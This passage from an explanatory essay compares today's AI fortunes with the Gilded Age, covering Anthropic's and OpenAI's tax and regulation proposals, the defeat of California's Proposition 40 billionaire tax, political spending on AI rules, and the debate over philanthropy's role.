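A capital gains tax could therefore cost the founders more than a wealth tax, but they would decide when to pay it and owe nothing on shares they gave to charity. The June proposal is compatible with their plan to give away most of their shares and keep control of the company. It is still a real offer, because they would lose billions on any large sale for their own benefit. A tax on AI companies would be harder for them to avoid. It would reduce the value of all Anthropic's shares, including those in its Public Benefit Fund.

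In June Amodei also called for binding safety rules, modelled on the regulation of aircraft. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the government could block a model that failed. The rules could force Anthropic to delay or cancel a product, but they would also apply to its competitors, and a rich company can pay for tests more easily than a small one.

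### OpenAI's proposals

In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper on how to spread the gains from AI. It calls for "higher taxes on capital gains at the top", more revenue from corporate income and possible taxes on automated labour (quoted in Angelo, *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, 2026). It also suggests a national public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses and distribute the returns to citizens, with AI companies supplying part of the initial money. *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (The Next Web, 2026) compares the fund to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue.

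The paper leaves out important numbers, so it is difficult to work out what this would cost OpenAI. Sanders's bill would take half of an AI company's stock, whereas OpenAI does not commit to any share. A higher corporate income tax costs little while a company is losing money, as OpenAI was in April. A tax on automated labour might cost it more, because many customers buy its products to save on wages. Employers in general would bear most of the cost of another proposal, trials of a 32-hour week without a pay cut.

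OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". The company offered research grants of up to $100,000 each and up to $1 million in credits for using its software. In May, its foundation committed $250 million to help workers and communities cope with disruption, Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* reports. That is about 0.2% of the foundation's $130 billion stake in OpenAI.

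The Next Web describes the paper as partly an attempt "to shape regulation before regulation shapes it", and notes that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* also suspects self-interest but takes the plan seriously, because it is more comprehensive than anything politicians have produced. Both may be right, since Congress could adopt a good idea from a self-interested company and add the numbers itself.

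Other technology billionaires have offered less of their own money. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now favours giving everyone access to AI computing power, which companies like his sell. Musk wants the federal government to pay everyone a high income. Bezos wants to exempt the lower-earning half of the country from federal income tax, and has said that doubling his own taxes would not help a teacher in Queens.

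### California's billionaire tax

An early test of Amodei's warning came in California, where the healthcare workers' union SEIU-UHW proposed a tax on billionaires, Proposition 40, for the November 2026 ballot. ABC News' *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects* (2026) explains that the tax was a response to federal cuts in health funding. AI was therefore not its main cause, although AI had added to many of the fortunes the measure would have taxed.

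Anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026 and had more than $1 billion would have paid a one-time tax of 5% of their net worth. Hong (2026), in *Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*, reports that about 90% of the money would have gone to healthcare and the rest to education and food assistance. The union expected the tax to raise $100 billion, while the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst expected "tens of billions".

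Opponents argued that billionaires would leave and take their future income tax with them. Wallace (2026), in *Sergey Brin’s $102 million helped sink California’s billionaire tax*, reports the Legislative Analyst's estimate that departures would cost the state less than $1 billion a year. The highest estimate from economists at the conservative Hoover Institution is that the state would lose $5.8 billion a year in income tax if every billionaire left. At that rate, the losses would exceed the revenue from the billionaire tax after about 17 years if the tax raised the $100 billion that the union hoped for, or after about five years if it raised only $30 billion. These figures exclude companies that founders might start elsewhere, which nobody can estimate with much confidence.

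Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax from early on, though he said he would support a national tax on billionaires. In June the union offered to cut the rate from 5% to 2%, but the two sides could not agree, and the original version went to the voters.

The tax's opponents also put two measures of their own on the ballot. If Proposition 40 had passed, either Proposition 41 or 42 would have voided it by winning more votes. Proposition 42 also amended the state constitution to ban new state taxes on personal property, including shares, business stakes and intellectual property.

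*California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (Hwang, 2026) reports that wealthy opponents spent $378 million, including on the campaigns for the two rival measures. Supporters of the tax raised $33.5 million. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million to the main opposition committee. *Fortune* estimated that he might owe $13 billion if the tax passed, although he now lists an address in Nevada and might have disputed that he was a California resident. If the estimate was right, raising the chance of defeat by one percentage point would have saved him an expected $130 million, more than he gave.

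| Measure | What it would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 40 | Tax billionaires' wealth once, at 5% | Failed, 47.2% to 52.8% |
| Proposition 41 | Void Proposition 40 if it won more votes | Failed |
| Proposition 42 | Ban new state taxes on financial assets | Passed narrowly |
| Income tax extension | Keep higher rates on individual incomes above $371,000 | Passed |

ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that only another popular vote, not the legislature, can undo Proposition 42. The union had already said it would try again in 2028 if the legislature did not find money for healthcare. *California rejects billionaire tax after Brin spends $102m to stop it* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes backers of the tax who called the result "a temporary victory" for the billionaires. The backers now have to persuade voters to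 repeal a constitutional ban as well as pass a tax.

### Whose money it was, and how much it mattered

Brin and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, another large donor, became billionaires through Google's search advertising, though Google's work on AI has since made its shares more valuable. Jensen Huang, whose wealth comes from Nvidia's AI chips, told Bloomberg in January that he was fine with paying the tax. The campaign therefore defended technology wealth in general, and it is weaker evidence of how the founders of Anthropic or OpenAI would respond to a similar tax.

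Proposition 40 would have passed if about 3% of voters had switched sides, so the money could have decided the vote. But money did not guarantee a win, since the same committee backed Proposition 41 and it failed.

The California Democratic Party supported the tax, but Newsom, the state's Planned Parenthood organisation and the California Teachers Association opposed it, arguing that a single payment would not solve the state's budget problems. Their opposition gave voters who trusted them a reason to vote no, even if they had not seen an advertisement. San Francisco and Los Angeles counties backed the tax, but Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, rejected it.

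Voters may also prefer taxes on income to taxes on assets. LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes* (2026) counts five tax questions on the California ballot and describes the results as mixed signals. In the same election, Washington voters kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters approved an 8.4% rate on income above that level. Spending on those measures was far lower. Billionaires fought the only wealth tax hardest, so we cannot separate the effect of the campaign from any dislike of wealth taxes.

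The result counts against Amodei's prediction for now. Billionaires rejected a tax they considered bad, did not have to offer a better one, and won a ban on future attempts. He could reply that the contest is not over, or that voters who approved higher income taxes had chosen something closer to what he considers a good tax. But Brin's side paid for a campaign and used the constitution, and made no effort to win over the public with gifts like Carnegie's libraries.

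### Money on both sides of regulation

AI companies and their investors have also spent money on elections to support their differing views on regulation. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour light national rules for AI over stricter state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which backs candidates in both parties who support AI safeguards.

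Anthropic's gift was a political contribution, separate from its Public Benefit Fund. Companies often give money to politicians who might regulate them, but they rarely support candidates who want stricter rules for their own industry. In June, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on testing and job losses. Critics of corporate power may still object to both sides, because a member of Congress who depends on Anthropic's money to win a seat may become less willing to accept regulation that Anthropic opposes.

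The Trump administration has mostly favoured light regulation. In December 2025 the President signed an order against burdensome state AI rules. After he met technology executives at the White House in September 2026, he said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. In 1911, by contrast, Taft's government was suing to break up Standard Oil while Rockefeller's son asked for a charter.

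Congress has not passed a law regulating the most advanced AI, but Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals pending in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
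| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some harms |

Schiff's bill resembles what Amodei asked for in June. The SAFE AI Act could burden developers more, because it would let the government require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow. All three deal with safety rather than the owners' fortunes. Senator Elizabeth Warren has separately called for taxes on wealth and data centres. An AI company could therefore accept strict testing and still face demands to pay more tax, and paying it would not make the company's models safer.

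Anthropic's gifts did not end criticism of its approach to safety. On 18 November, about a month after Anthropic announced its fund, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it. The organisers also criticised the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

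The signers chose to sign, so we can infer little about wider opinion from their number. Some were safety researchers and others wanted faster AI development, so they may not have agreed on what Anthropic should do. But they objected to how the company builds AI, and a larger donation would not have addressed that. New Castle's streetcar workers had rejected Carnegie's library for a similar reason.

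### The argument over the Gilded Age comparison

In *What Will Happen When the A.I. Barons Give Back?*, Wallace-Wells (2026) likens the billionaires' recent proposals to trial balloons for a new social compact. He introduces Nan Ransohoff's idea that AI wealth will produce a third wave of American philanthropy, following the industrialists in the first wave and the Gates Foundation and the Giving Pledge in the second. The earlier waves are a reasonable guide to how much donors may give, but they don't show that giving made the public less hostile. The first wave coincided with the break-up of Standard Oil and the first modern income tax.

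Amodei makes the comparison to urge the rich to give more. He writes that Rockefeller and Carnegie felt a strong obligation to society and that this spirit "seems to be increasingly missing today". Carnegie's 1889 essay does express that obligation. But Carnegie also cut his workers' pay after Homestead, and Rockefeller's son fought the miners' union while the family foundation was starting work. Their sense of duty did not extend to sharing control of their companies. Amodei asks today's rich to give away "both their wealth and their power", but Anthropic's founders have so far arranged to give away their wealth while keeping much of their power.

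He also compares the sizes of the fortunes. Rockefeller's was about 2% of American output, which would be $600 billion today, and Musk had already passed that in January. Anthropic's seven founders together own shares worth about 0.6% of output, less than a third of Rockefeller's 2%.

OpenAI draws a different lesson from the same period. In its paper, it compares the present with the Progressive Era and the New Deal, and argues that earlier technological changes needed "proactive political choices" before most people benefited. Those choices were laws, such as those that created the income tax and protected unions. OpenAI is therefore using the comparison to argue for legislation, and it gives philanthropy a small part.

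Amodei himself makes the best published argument against relying on the comparison. When machines replaced farm workers, those workers could move to factories, because the machines could do only some kinds of work. He expects AI to do nearly all kinds, including the new jobs that would normally appear. He also worries that democracy depends on the economy needing ordinary people. Carnegie needed workers to make steel, so they could stop his mill by striking. If AI companies need far fewer people, opponents will have to rely more on votes and lawsuits. That could make a new settlement harder to win, though it might also make voters angrier.

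Priya Shanker, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, finds a more hopeful precedent in Carnegie's libraries, which she sees as civic institutions that helped people take part in public life. She contrasts them with Mark Zuckerberg's $100 million attempt to reform schools in Newark, New Jersey, which she considers too top-down. She advises AI donors to learn from the older foundations, because legitimacy "cannot be bought".

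Shanker leaves out the workers who fought Carnegie's libraries, but the way Carnegie gave the libraries supports her argument. Residents could reject his terms, and in some towns they did. Neither Anthropic's fund nor its founders' pledge yet gives the people it is supposed to help a similar chance to refuse.
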